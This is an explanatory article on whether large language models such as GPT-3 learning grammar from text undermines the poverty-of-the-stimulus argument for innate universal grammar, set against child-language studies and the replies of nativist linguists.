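# Do large language models learn grammar from text alone? Minimal pairs, probes and the debate over innate grammar

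## Grammar, innateness and what a language model is

Children master most of the grammar of the language around them by about the age of five, from everyday speech rather than lessons. Linguists and psychologists have disagreed since the 1960s about how they do this. Nativists hold that humans are born with biases specific to language, which steer a child towards the right grammar. They call this endowment universal grammar, and the linguist Noam Chomsky gave the view its modern form. Empiricists hold that general learning abilities and a child's ordinary experience are enough.

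Large language models entered this dispute because they seem to test the empiricist position. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text so far. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, started with no grammar written into it. After training to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, it produced well-formed English. What this implies about children depends on what nativists argue and on what kind of thing a language model is.

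### The rule for yes/no questions

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will", "is", "can" or "did") to the front. "The man will leave" becomes "Will the man leave?" A learner who has met only short sentences like this one could describe the pattern in at least two ways:

- The first-auxiliary rule: go through the statement from left to right and front the first auxiliary.
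- The main-auxiliary rule: front the auxiliary of the main clause, which follows the whole subject.

A learner cannot work out which rule English uses from a sentence with a single auxiliary, because it fits both. "The man who did read the book will leave" can distinguish the rules because its subject, "the man who did read the book", contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary.

| Statement | First-auxiliary rule | Main-auxiliary rule |
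|---|---|---|
| The man will leave. | Will the man leave? | Will the man leave? |
| The man who did read the book will leave. | Did the man who read the book will leave? | Will the man who did read the book leave? |

Only the main-auxiliary rule gives an English question in both rows. To apply it, a speaker has to know where the subject ends, and a subject can be any length. Linguists call this property structure dependence, meaning that grammatical rules refer to phrases and their nesting, not to the linear order of words. As Crain and Nakayama (1987) point out in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, the first-auxiliary rule looks easier to compute, and it fits the simple sentences that children presumably hear first.

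Another candidate rule fronts the last auxiliary. It happens to get the sentence about the man and the book right, but it turns "The dog is chasing the cat that is running" into "Is the dog is chasing the cat that running?" Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, add a deliberately absurd rule: front the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. "Will" is the third word of "The man will leave", so this rule also forms the correct question. A learner with no preferences among rules would have no reason to find it absurd.

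### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Nativists take the question rule as their standard example of knowledge that children could not have got from what they hear. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, break the reasoning into five steps. Applied to questions, they run like this:

1. The child has to find the correct rule among many candidates, which include the main-auxiliary rule, the first-auxiliary rule and the stranger ones.
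2. The speech that reaches the child is finite and noisy, and it is compatible with most of the candidates.
3. Children reliably arrive at the main-auxiliary rule all the same.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could pick that rule out from such input.
5. So children must have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

Step 2 concerns particular kinds of evidence. Direct positive evidence consists of sentences that show the correct form of the construction to be learned, here questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Negative evidence is information that a form is wrong, such as a parent's correction. Nativists hold that children get almost none of either, and Crain and Nakayama add that children tend to ignore the corrections they do get. Children are left mostly with indirect evidence from related constructions, which nativists claim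 is consistent with several hypotheses.

Chomsky used the question example in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) and returned to it many times. By 1975 he was writing that "the principle of structure-dependence is not learned" and is part of the conditions for learning a language. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, trace the name "poverty of the stimulus" to Chomsky's *Rules and Representations* (1980), where he presented the argument as a variant of a classical one in the theory of knowledge. Plato's case for innate geometry is an argument of the same kind. Pullum and Scholz also complain that hardly anyone states the argument properly. They found thirteen separate claims made under its name, including that children learn fast, that nobody rewards them for it, and that the speech around them is full of errors. In the version they consider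 strongest, the sentences that would show a child the right rule exist but are so uncommon that a typical child will not hear enough of them.

Step 5 requires universal grammar. On a weak reading, this is only whatever lets human infants, unlike frogs and spiders, learn a language, and Pullum and Scholz call that a platitude that nobody disputes. The contested reading gives this innate endowment specific content. Chomsky suggested in 1980 that the mind's notation for grammatical rules cannot express "leftmost". If so, a child never has to reject the first-auxiliary rule, because the child cannot formulate it.

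This would also solve a problem that more data might not. Suppose a child adopted the first-auxiliary rule and then heard "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Hearing one form does not show the child that another is impossible, so, as Crain and Nakayama observe, the child could keep the rule and add a second way of forming questions.

### How rare the deciding sentences are

For a long time, step 2 was only an assertion. Chomsky claimed that a person might go through much or all of life without meeting a deciding sentence. Pullum and Scholz searched for such sentences and quickly found some. In a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the fifteenth question was one: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" One recorded session between a two-year-old called Nina and her caregivers contained three more, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

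Pullum and Scholz estimated from such searches that at least 1% of questions are of the deciding kind. They applied this estimate to a child in a family on welfare, who hears relatively little speech, perhaps 10 million words by the age of three. If utterances average four words and three in ten are questions, the child hears 750,000 questions, of which 7,500 would be of the deciding kind. If the estimate were ten times too high, 750 would remain. Pullum and Scholz asked the defenders of the argument to say how many would be enough.

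Legate and Yang replied with a full count. The session that Pullum and Scholz had used was the richest of the 56 in the Nina recordings. Across all 56, adults produced 46,499 sentences, of which 14, or about 0.03%, were deciding ones. In the recordings of another child, Adam, the figure was 4 out of 20,372, or about 0.02%. All 18 were questions with "what" or "where", and none was a yes/no question of the kind in the textbook example. (Legate and Yang print 0.068% and 0.045%, which other authors have repeated as shares of all sentences, but these are shares of the questions.) Yang and colleagues put the rate at 0.22% in their own count, which is still very small.

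To judge whether this is too little, Legate and Yang compared it with the evidence for another rule of English grammar, that sentences need a subject. Toddlers learning English leave out subjects until about the age of three. The evidence that English requires them comes from sentences with an empty "there", such as "There is a dog outside", which make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. Legate and Yang argue that if children learn the question rule at the same age, the sentences that teach it should be about as common, but those sentences are forty times rarer.

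The comparison is ingenious, but it rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that children master the question rule by three years and two months. Legate and Yang chose that age because it was the age of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's study, but the younger half of those children got most of the questions wrong in one way or another. The second is that only deciding sentences can teach the rule. Even at Nina's low rate, a child who hears 750,000 questions by the age of three would hear about 500 deciding ones. Whether 500 is enough depends on the learner, and in 2002 neither side had a learner to test.

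### What children do

Step 3 is a claim about children's behaviour, usually supported by citing Crain and Nakayama's experiment. They had 30 children, aged between three years two months and five years eleven months, put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll. An experimenter would say "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", and the child had to form the question. Every test sentence had a relative clause inside its subject, so the first-auxiliary rule would have produced errors such as "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

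The children gave 168 answers, of which 67 (40%) were ungrammatical. The younger half made errors in 62% of their answers and the older half in 20%. None of the 67 errors came from moving the auxiliary out of the relative clause. In 39 of them the child added an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15 the child restarted the question partway through, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?"

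Crain and Nakayama set these restarts aside as the sort of slip adults make, relying on Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a speaker knows of the language, while performance is what the speaker says or does on a particular occasion, when memory, attention and tiredness also play a part. A person who loses track of a long sentence has not lost a rule of grammar. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes evidence harder to interpret, since somebody has to decide which errors reflect a speaker's knowledge and which are noise. The same decision comes up whenever a language model gets a sentence wrong.

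The extra-auxiliary errors are more of a problem for the nativist reading. Nearly all the test sentences contained "is" twice, so when a child added a third "is" at the front, nobody could tell which of the two the child had copied. Copying the first would fit a linear rule. Crain and Nakayama ran a further experiment on these errors and maintained their conclusion that children only ever consider structure-dependent rules.

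Later work weakened it. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, ran two similar studies and found that children occasionally make the error that Crain and Nakayama never saw. Six- and seven-year-olds tested on auxiliaries other than "is" produced questions such as "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" The pattern of extra auxiliaries also suggested that children were sensitive to which words tend to occur together in the speech they hear. The claim that children never make the error is therefore false, but they seldom make it, and a theory of learning still has to explain why.

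### Biases for language and biases for learning in general

Every learner that goes beyond its examples needs an inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Without one, it would have no basis for choosing among them. Both sides of the innateness debate accept this but dispute whether the bias that children need is specific to language.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, show where that question enters the argument. If children behave as they do, and their input alone does not single out the rule, it follows only that they have some more abstract knowledge that narrows the options. To conclude that this knowledge is innate, one also has to show that they could not have learned it earlier or from other sentences. The argument so far also does not show that the knowledge is specific to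 language, because limits on memory or a general preference for simple explanations might narrow the options.

They tested this possibility with an idealised learner that weighs grammars by Bayes' rule:

p(G, T | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G | T) × p(T)

Here D is the speech the learner receives, G is a specific grammar, and T is the type of grammar, either one with phrases nested inside phrases or one that strings words together in a line. p(T) is the same for every type, so the learner starts with no preference for nesting. p(G | T) is higher for simpler grammars, and p(D | G) is higher for grammars that fit the speech closely. The best grammar therefore has the best trade-off between simplicity and fit. A list of every sentence pattern fits perfectly but is very complex, while a grammar that lets any word follow any other is very simple but fits badly.

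Perfors and colleagues used 21,671 sentences that adults had said to Adam, with each word replaced by its category (noun, auxiliary and so on). The grammar with nested phrases did best, even with just a few hours' worth of conversation. It also generated the correct form of the complex question, although the data contained no such questions. This is because the evidence for phrases comes from the whole language, so a learner who has adopted phrases to account for everything else needs little or no extra evidence for the question rule.

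This is persuasive as a demonstration of what is possible in principle, but Perfors and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They gave their learner the word categories and the ability to represent nested phrases, wrote many of the candidate grammars by hand, and did not model how a child would search for them. A nativist can answer that the ability to represent nested phrases is the innate part. Perfors and colleagues reply that people also use nested representations for family trees and plans, which would make the ability a general one. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) go further in *Child language acquisition*. After reviewing five areas in which linguists have invoked universal grammar, including structure dependence, they conclude that universal grammar does not help to explain how children learn. Pullum and Scholz say they are agnostic, although many people read their article as an attack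 on nativism.

### Predicting the next word

A language model is another kind of learner to examine, one that people can build and train. All modern neural models are trained in the same way. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. It receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each item in its vocabulary being the next one. The training procedure then shifts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this over the whole text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a sentence, and researchers usually work with its negative logarithm, the surprisal.

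The oldest kind of language model, the n-gram model, has no neural network. It predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, using counts from its training text. A trigram model estimates how likely "leave" is after "the book" by dividing the number of times "the book leave" occurs in the text by the number of times "the book" occurs. In "Will the man who did read the book leave?", the form "leave" depends on "will", seven words earlier, but a trigram model uses only the two preceding words. Lengthening the window does not help much, because nearly every nine-word sequence the model is given does not occur in its training text.

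Even so, such models can appear to know the question rule. In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, Reali and Christiansen trained models on speech to children. The models used only the one or two preceding words to predict the next, yet they correctly classified 96% of test questions as grammatical or ungrammatical. This can happen because "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" contains the pair "who smiling", which English speakers hardly ever say, and one rare pair can give the whole sentence a low probability. According to Yang and colleagues, later tests found that this success did not carry over to other types of sentence. A preference for the right question is therefore weak evidence of a structure-dependent rule unless the test rules out such shortcuts.

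Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) remove the fixed window. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text as a fixed-length list of numbers. At each word, learned switches called gates control how much of the old summary to erase, how much of the new word to add, and how much to use for the next prediction. With suitable gate settings, the network can carry the information that "will" still needs its verb across a relative clause of any moderate length. Whether it does so depends on training, because its design has no built-in notion of a clause.

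The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, drops the running summary. When it predicts the word after "book", it can use every earlier word directly. In an operation called attention, it computes a weight for each of these words, higher for those more useful to the prediction, and combines information from all of them in those proportions. A transformer performs many such operations side by side and stacks them in layers, so that later layers work on the results of earlier ones. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers add a signal that marks each word's place in the sequence. A standard transformer therefore has linear position built in, which is the property that the rejected first-auxiliary rule relies on. If it represents phrases, it has to learn to do so in training.

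### GPT-3 and its versions

GPT-3 is a transformer with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, with some books and the English Wikipedia. That is thousands of times as much language as a child hears.

OpenAI's engineers built in a vocabulary of word pieces, which they had derived from how often letter sequences occur in text. They also fixed the layered design, the position signals and the rule that the model may use only earlier text, and they set next-word prediction as the goal. They supplied no parts of speech, phrase boundaries, sentence diagrams or list of good and bad sentences. The network is still not a neutral learner, since any design favours some generalisations over others. A collection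 of web pages on that scale will also include some grammar lessons, in usage guides and discussions of what is correct English.

The name GPT-3 covers several systems, and research papers do not always keep them apart. The base model, which OpenAI offered to customers as davinci, had next-word training and nothing more. Two later models that often appear in studies of grammar, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, went through further training on human judgments. Papers disagree about the method, and some describe text-davinci-002 as a product of reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's model index for researchers settles the point:

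- For text-davinci-002, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning. It continued training on answers that people had written and on model outputs to which human raters had given the top score, seven out of seven.
- For text-davinci-003, OpenAI did use reinforcement learning. People compared outputs, OpenAI trained a separate reward model on their choices, and it then adjusted the language model to earn higher rewards.

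According to the same index, OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer base model trained on both text and program code, rather than directly on davinci. OpenAI describes text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002.

This difference matters for the debate over innate grammar. Results from davinci are evidence about what a network can learn by predicting text, but results from text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 also reflect human ratings. Raters who mark down a badly formed answer supply a little of the negative evidence that, on the nativist account, children learn grammar without.

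## The case that language models undermine innate grammar

Empiricists draw both strong and weak conclusions from models like GPT-3, and these need different evidence. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues that the models are the best available theory of language and that they refute Chomsky's approach. Others conclude only that if a model can learn some piece of grammar without a built-in rule for it, a child may be able to as well.

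### Language models as theories of language

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) criticizes generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded, which describes a language by explicit rules that generate its sentences. In a draft he circulated in 2023, he wrote that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" in that tradition. In the published chapter, he says only that they undermine strong claims.

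He starts with what the models can do. Early in 2023 he asked ChatGPT to explain in a story how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, and it produced a page of coherent, grammatical prose that he could not find on the web. He also cites SyntaxGym, a collection of controlled grammar tests on which a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, scored nearly 90%. The GPT-2 score is the better evidence because GPT-2 had learned only by predicting text, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on human feedback.

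Piantadosi then argues that a trained model is a scientific theory. He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, r, or to its square. The physicist can write one equation that contains both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

Measurements then determine the value of α. If the best value is close to 0, the data favor the inverse-square law, so choosing a parameter amounts to choosing a theory. A neural network's parameters can express a vast range of possible rules, and training finds the setting that fits the text best. On this view, the trained network embodies a theory of English. That theory also has a test score, whereas Piantadosi complains that generative linguists never entered a system of their own in SyntaxGym.

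The analogy is weak in one respect, because the physicist knows which law each value of α stands for, but nobody can read a grammar off GPT-3's parameters. Piantadosi accepts this, but replies that some things, such as share prices, may have no theory simple enough for people to grasp, and science studies them anyway. His argument therefore assumes that a theory of language should be judged mainly by how well it predicts. Generative linguists want to know why languages have the rules they have, and many of them reject this assumption, including Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, and Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*.

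To extend the argument to innateness, Piantadosi adds that the engineers built in none of the principles that generative linguists had called indispensable. These include the binding principles, which govern what words like "himself" can refer to, and the constraints that rule out questions like "Which is John fixing bikes?" The networks learned to follow most such patterns, although their design let them learn a huge range of others. Piantadosi first called this learning in an "unconstrained" space and later conceded that "relatively unconstrained" would have been better.

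Piantadosi also offers an answer to the problem of negative evidence. A learner that predicts does not need to be told that a form is wrong, because its probabilities must add up to one. Any probability it gives to "Did the man who read the book will leave?" leaves less for questions that people do ask, so training lowers that probability. As he puts it, the best theory of what the model does see excludes such sentences. Nativists had often cited mathematical proofs that learning from examples alone is impossible. In response, he cites Chater and Vitányi (2007), who showed that an ideal learner could find the right grammar among all computable ones from positive examples only. That learner has unlimited computing power, however, so the result does not show what a child can do.

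Chomsky once objected that a child cannot set a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds. Piantadosi replies that the parameters are not independent, and that one sentence with the subject before the verb can shift millions of them at once. The objection would also rule out learning by the brain, which has to set far more connections in the same time.

Piantadosi also sees no need to separate syntax sharply from meaning. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense, and linguists in his tradition take it to show that syntax is a system of its own. A language model has no separate component for syntax. It represents each word as a long list of numbers that reflects both what the word means and where it can occur. Yet when Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten sentences like Chomsky's, its sentences followed the pattern, including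 "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly." Critics noted that many of the ten made some sense, unlike Chomsky's. Even ten grammatical sentences that made no sense would show only that a system can pick out grammatical form without a separate syntax component, and people might still have one.

The philosopher Gabe Dupre, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026), points out how far this departs from the usual debate. Proponents of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus assume that adults know a system of discrete rules and ask how children acquire it. Piantadosi denies that adults know such a system. On his account, their knowledge is graded and mixed up with meaning, which makes it easier to learn from examples. He must then explain the patterns that led linguists to posit the rules, and Dupre thinks most of that work remains to be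 done.

The claim about theories and the claim about innateness are also independent. A network could be the best available description of what adults know even if it learned in a way no child could. Piantadosi acknowledges that the models train on far more language than a child hears. He expects them to use most of the extra data to learn about the world rather than syntax, and he predicted in 2023 that networks would be able to learn from far less.

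### Learning without a built-in grammar

Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2023), writing when GPT-3 and its first successors were new, argued in *Large Language Models Demonstrate the Potential of Statistical Learning in Language* that the models had already shown that a learner can acquire human-like grammatical language without a built-in grammar, despite clear weaknesses in meaning and in the use of language. This claim does not depend on treating models as theories. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) repeated it in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* and added that the models' statistical learning differs from that of people, for whom interaction matters.

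Their argument is a possibility proof. Nativists say that a learner without language-specific biases could not acquire a certain rule from a certain kind of input, so one such learner that does acquire it is enough to refute them. Linzen (2019), in *Response to Pater*, had already proposed using neural networks to test whether particular innate constraints are necessary. He told the linguist Marco Baroni that if a simulation showed that the input was plentiful, "maybe there's nothing to explain!" (quoted in Baroni's *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, 2021).

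Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, set out when a result of this kind carries over to children. They call anything that makes a learner more likely to acquire a piece of knowledge an advantage. An advantage can be in the learner, such as an innate bias, or in the environment, such as a helpful kind of sentence. To find out whether an advantage is necessary, an experimenter runs an ablation, which means training a model without the advantage and testing it for the knowledge.

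Their example uses sentences with three levels of embedded clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives." To test the claim that learners have to hear sentences like this to know that the last verb must be "lives" and not "live", the experimenter deletes all of them from the training text, trains a model on the rest and checks whether it still prefers "lives". If it does, the model did not need them. Whether a child could also do without them depends on three conditions.

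*The model must have the knowledge.* Researchers usually check this by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a grammatical sentence and a near-identical ungrammatical one. This is indirect evidence, because two systems can behave alike but work differently inside. Reali and Christiansen's word-pair models, for example, favoured the right questions without containing anything like the rule. Dupre adds that the nativist argument concerns what people know rather than what they say, so a model that gives the right answers without having learned the rule does not refute the argument.

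*The model must not have had richer evidence than a child.* Warstadt and Bowman estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or tens of millions to 100 million by puberty. They equate GPT-3's training text to about 20,000 years of human experience. Much of that text was edited writing, with punctuation marking where phrases and sentences end. GPT-3 is therefore far from meeting this condition, and its success refutes only the stronger claim that no amount of text could teach English grammar to a network without built-in structure.

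Some linguists did make that stronger claim. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) cites a 2015 review in which Everaert and colleagues held that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone supplied the formal structure.

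*The model must not have a helpful bias of its own.* Warstadt and Bowman give a definition of how much innate help a learner has:

A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e for which L(e) is in H\*

Here L is the learner and e is an environment, such as the speech one child might hear. P(e) is the probability of that environment, L(e) is the grammar the learner arrives at in it, and H\* is the set of grammars that would pass as a native speaker's. The result is the probability that the learner ends up with an acceptable grammar in an environment drawn at random according to P. A network that did so in environments with a combined probability of 0.7 would score 0.7. Nobody can calculate this probability for children, and estimating it for a network would mean training the network many times on different samples, so the definition is more useful for clear thinking than for measurement.

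The definition does show that a model need not be a blank slate. It may have general biases, provided they are no stronger than a person's and none is specific to language. It also shows that a more flexible learner is not always better off, because a restriction helps if it removes wrong grammars and leaves the right one. Perfors and colleagues' idealised learner had a helpful restriction of this kind, a short list of grammar types, which a transformer lacks.

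Transformers may have a subtler bias. Dupre suggests that attention could amount to something like the bias towards nested phrases that nativists attribute to children. Warstadt and Bowman think current networks probably have some advantage over people, and they doubt that anyone can say exactly what counts as "specific to language". Chomsky himself now identifies the innate core of grammar with an operation called Merge, which joins two elements into a unit and can apply again to the result. He has suggested that Merge first evolved for thought.

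Under these conditions, researchers can learn more from a success than from a failure. A network that reads only text lacks the sights, tone of voice and conversation that a child has, so learning a rule without them is stronger evidence, while a failure may be due to one of those gaps. A failure would count heavily only in a model with every advantage that a child has, and nobody can build one. Ablations can therefore weaken the nativist case much more easily than they can support it. Even a clean success removes only the argument that a rule must be innate. The rule may still be innate, because a child born with it is better off than one who has to learn it.

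Experimenters have begun to run such tests at a realistic scale. Yang and colleagues, for example, found that transformers learned a good deal about the disputed constructions from about 10 million words that included no direct positive evidence for them, though the models learned less efficiently than children do.

### Soft biases instead of hard limits

Futrell and Mahowald reject both Piantadosi's dismissal of linguistic theory and the view that language models are irrelevant to it. Their main target is the kind of explanation in which universal grammar, by limiting the grammars a child can consider, accounts for both how children learn from little evidence and why the world's languages resemble one another. This seemed compelling because statisticians had long believed that any learner needs such limits, and that a learner flexible enough to memorise its examples would do so and then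 fail on new ones.

Large neural networks did not fit this expectation. As researchers add parameters to a network, its errors on new data first fall and then rise, as the old theory predicts. But once the network has more than enough parameters to memorise all its training data, the errors fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Futrell and Mahowald explain this by saying that the network can represent bad generalisations but training favours simple ones. This bias is a soft preference for some generalisations over others, whereas universal grammar in its classic form sets a hard limit on what is possible.

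Transformers tend not to learn rules whose outcome flips when a single element changes, such as a rule that a word is well formed only if it contains an odd number of "s" sounds. A transformer can represent such a rule, but only with finely balanced parameters. A small change to any of them makes the rule less sensitive, so training, which works by small changes, is unlikely to settle on it. No known human language has a rule of this kind either. Futrell and Mahowald take this match between transformers and human languages as a sign that biases useful for learning in general can also suit language.

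This weakens the claim that hard limits are logically necessary. It does not show that children lack them, and Futrell and Mahowald still call them a viable hypothesis. Double descent also concerns whether a flexible learner generalises well, and does not settle how few examples it needs, which is the question in the poverty of the stimulus argument. Futrell and Mahowald concede that this form of the argument survives, because networks have not learned from the amount and kind of language that a child gets. But they see no evidence that built-in grammar would close the gap. Networks designed around sentence structure learn somewhat faster but still fall far short of children.

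*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries in 2026. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) clarify that language models "do not argue against innate biases". In their view, the models count against the idea that these biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute. Futrell and Mahowald allow that soft biases might be both innate and specific to language, which many nativists could accept.

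Several commentators did not believe this middle ground exists. Rawski and Heinz called it an illusion, and Howitt and Lidz placed the authors with those who think language models make linguistic theory obsolete. The authors deny this, arguing that concepts such as "grammatical subject" describe something real, whether innate or learned, because nobody could predict or explain verb agreement concisely without them. But they do lean to one side, since they count the models' success as support for the tradition that explains language by patterns of use and see no comparable support for generative grammar.

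McCoy's commentary, *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), questions this point by suggesting that networks might succeed because they have come to implement the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics, because a learner with few built-in assumptions would have converged on its theories. This finding would support the linguists' account of what grammar is but weaken their case that children must be born with it.

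## The nativist answer, and where the two sides part

Replies to Piantadosi came quickly, from Kodner and colleagues in August 2023 and Katzir in December, and others have followed, including Volenec and Reiss (2025). Nativists also object to the limited claim that a learner can acquire grammar without having one built in. They often run their four main objections together, but these are easier to judge separately because an argument that defeats Piantadosi's strong claim may not defeat the limited one.

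### Prediction and explanation

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (*New York Times*, 2023), ask the reader to imagine letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" describes what happens, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen without gravity. In their view, machine learning stops at description and prediction because it contains no hypotheses about causes. Linguists want to know why English allows some sentences and excludes others, and a set of probabilities does not explain this.

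Their example from language is "John is too stubborn to talk to", meaning that John can't be reasoned with. They suggest a program might read it as saying that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means John ate something. They report no test of this, so the example adds little to the argument.

Kodner and colleagues point to Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and had the planets move in circles upon circles. His system predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's sun-centred theory did when it first appeared, but Copernicus was closer to the truth. They also object to Piantadosi's comparison with a physicist who fits a parameter to decide between two laws of gravity. The physicist already had both laws from classical mechanics, whereas nobody gave GPT-3 a pair of candidate grammars to choose from. Kodner and colleagues prefer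 a comparison with the three-body problem, the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity, which has no general solution that physicists can write as a formula. Neural networks can forecast this motion well, but it would be absurd to replace Newton's laws with the network.

Their example of a linguistic explanation is verb agreement. English speakers say "she walks", not "she walk". On one generative account, the verb copies the person and number of its subject, and the structure of the sentence limits where it can copy from. This account also predicts that no language has a verb that always agrees with the third noun in the sentence, so finding such a language would count against it.

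Futrell and Mahowald answer with a case from vision research. Engineers built a neural network to label photographs, not to model the brain. Yet its early layers came to detect edges, as early visual processing in animals does, and its later layers responded in ways that matched later stages of vision in primates. They explain this with a principle from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. When a problem is hard because a solution must meet many constraints at once, few solutions exist, so different systems tend to arrive at similar ones. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, can be solved in scores of ways. Futrell and Mahowald argue that language is hard in the way vision is, so studying how a network predicts words may teach researchers something about people. They admit that the evidence for this is less clear in language than in vision.

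The objection is a serious problem for the strong claim, because nobody has yet extracted from the models the theory that Piantadosi attributes to them. It does not weaken the limited claim. Kodner and colleagues are right that jets reveal little about how birds fly, but the existence of jets does disprove the claim that flight requires flapping wings. The limited claim likewise uses the models to refute a claim about what is necessary.

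Kodner and colleagues would resist this use of the models. They reject Warstadt and Bowman's view that a model's successes are more informative than its failures, for two reasons. The first is that a system can match human behaviour by quite different means. This is correct, but Warstadt and Bowman need only show that a built-in grammar was unnecessary, and that does not require the model to work as a person does. The second, more damaging reason is that a model that passes a test by a shortcut has not succeeded at grammar.

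### What people know and what they say

Producing fluent text is not the same as having the knowledge of grammar that the nativist argument is about. Kodner and colleagues repeat a question that Cao asked Piantadosi in a public discussion. If two students get the same exam mark, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating, has the exam shown that they did the same thing?

Dupre gives a reason to expect this to happen with language models, in papers from 2021 and 2024 that he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. What people write depends on their grammar, beliefs, intentions and need to be understood, and a linguist's grammar is a theory of only the first of these. Training favours whatever compact patterns best predict text shaped by all of them, and separating out the grammar may not be the best way to predict it. Linguists also choose between grammars using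 evidence that plays no part in training, such as whether an analysis works for other languages or fits the way children develop. Dupre therefore doubts that a network that writes like a person will represent the language as a person does.

Katzir also argues from the errors that people and models make. In "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. People struggle with such sentences because they run out of working memory, but they often succeed when given more time, which suggests that they knew the grammar all along. GPT-3.5 failed on a similar sentence, and failed again when Katzir told it to think longer. He concludes that a model's errors always come from gaps in its knowledge.

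That conclusion is out of date. Katzir himself noted that GPT-4 seemed to handle these sentences, and developers have since trained models to do more computation before they answer, which helps with mathematics and reasoning. A model can now succeed with more time where it would otherwise fail, so a wrong answer no longer proves that it lacks the knowledge. This does not show that models know grammar as people do.

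Futrell and Mahowald answer the general point by arguing that nobody observes competence directly, even in people. Linguists infer a speaker's knowledge from judgments about sentences, and those judgments are themselves performance. Linguists can make the same kind of inference about a network, and they can also distinguish the information in its internal states from how well it uses that information.

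Some nativists go further and argue that a model could not, even in principle, have this knowledge. In *Large Language Models Are Not about Natural Language*, Bolhuis and colleagues (2025) argue that models analyse "flattened" strings of words, whereas the human mind builds nested structures. Futrell and Mahowald call this a mistake about learning. Children learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. Working with probabilities does not rule out nesting either, since linguists have long used grammars that build nested phrases and assign each a probability.

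This is a good answer to Bolhuis and colleagues but only a partial one to Dupre, who accepts that the matter is empirical. An empiricist can add that children also hear a mixture, because the speech around them reflects people's intentions and slips as well as their grammar. A nativist will reply that children can extract the grammar from this mixture because they are born to look for grammar. Researchers have to look inside the networks to get any further.

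Only this objection, of the four, threatens both claims. A theory that misdescribes what speakers know is a poor theory of language, although Piantadosi denies that speakers know a separate system of rules. The objection threatens the limited claim more, because that claim is false if the models acquired something other than grammar.

### Probability and grammaticality

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Only the first is grammatical. Since presumably nobody had ever said either, he argued that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English, so being grammatical could not be the same as being probable.

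The argument works against a model that only counts word sequences. If neither "colorless green" nor "green colorless" occurs in its training text, the counts give it no reason to prefer one order. A neural network can do better because it represents words by the contexts they appear in, so it can treat "colorless green ideas" like the many phrases that have two adjectives before a noun. Futrell and Mahowald complain that critics still use the 1957 argument against neural networks. They compare this to citing the Wright brothers' early flights as proof that jets cannot cross the Atlantic.

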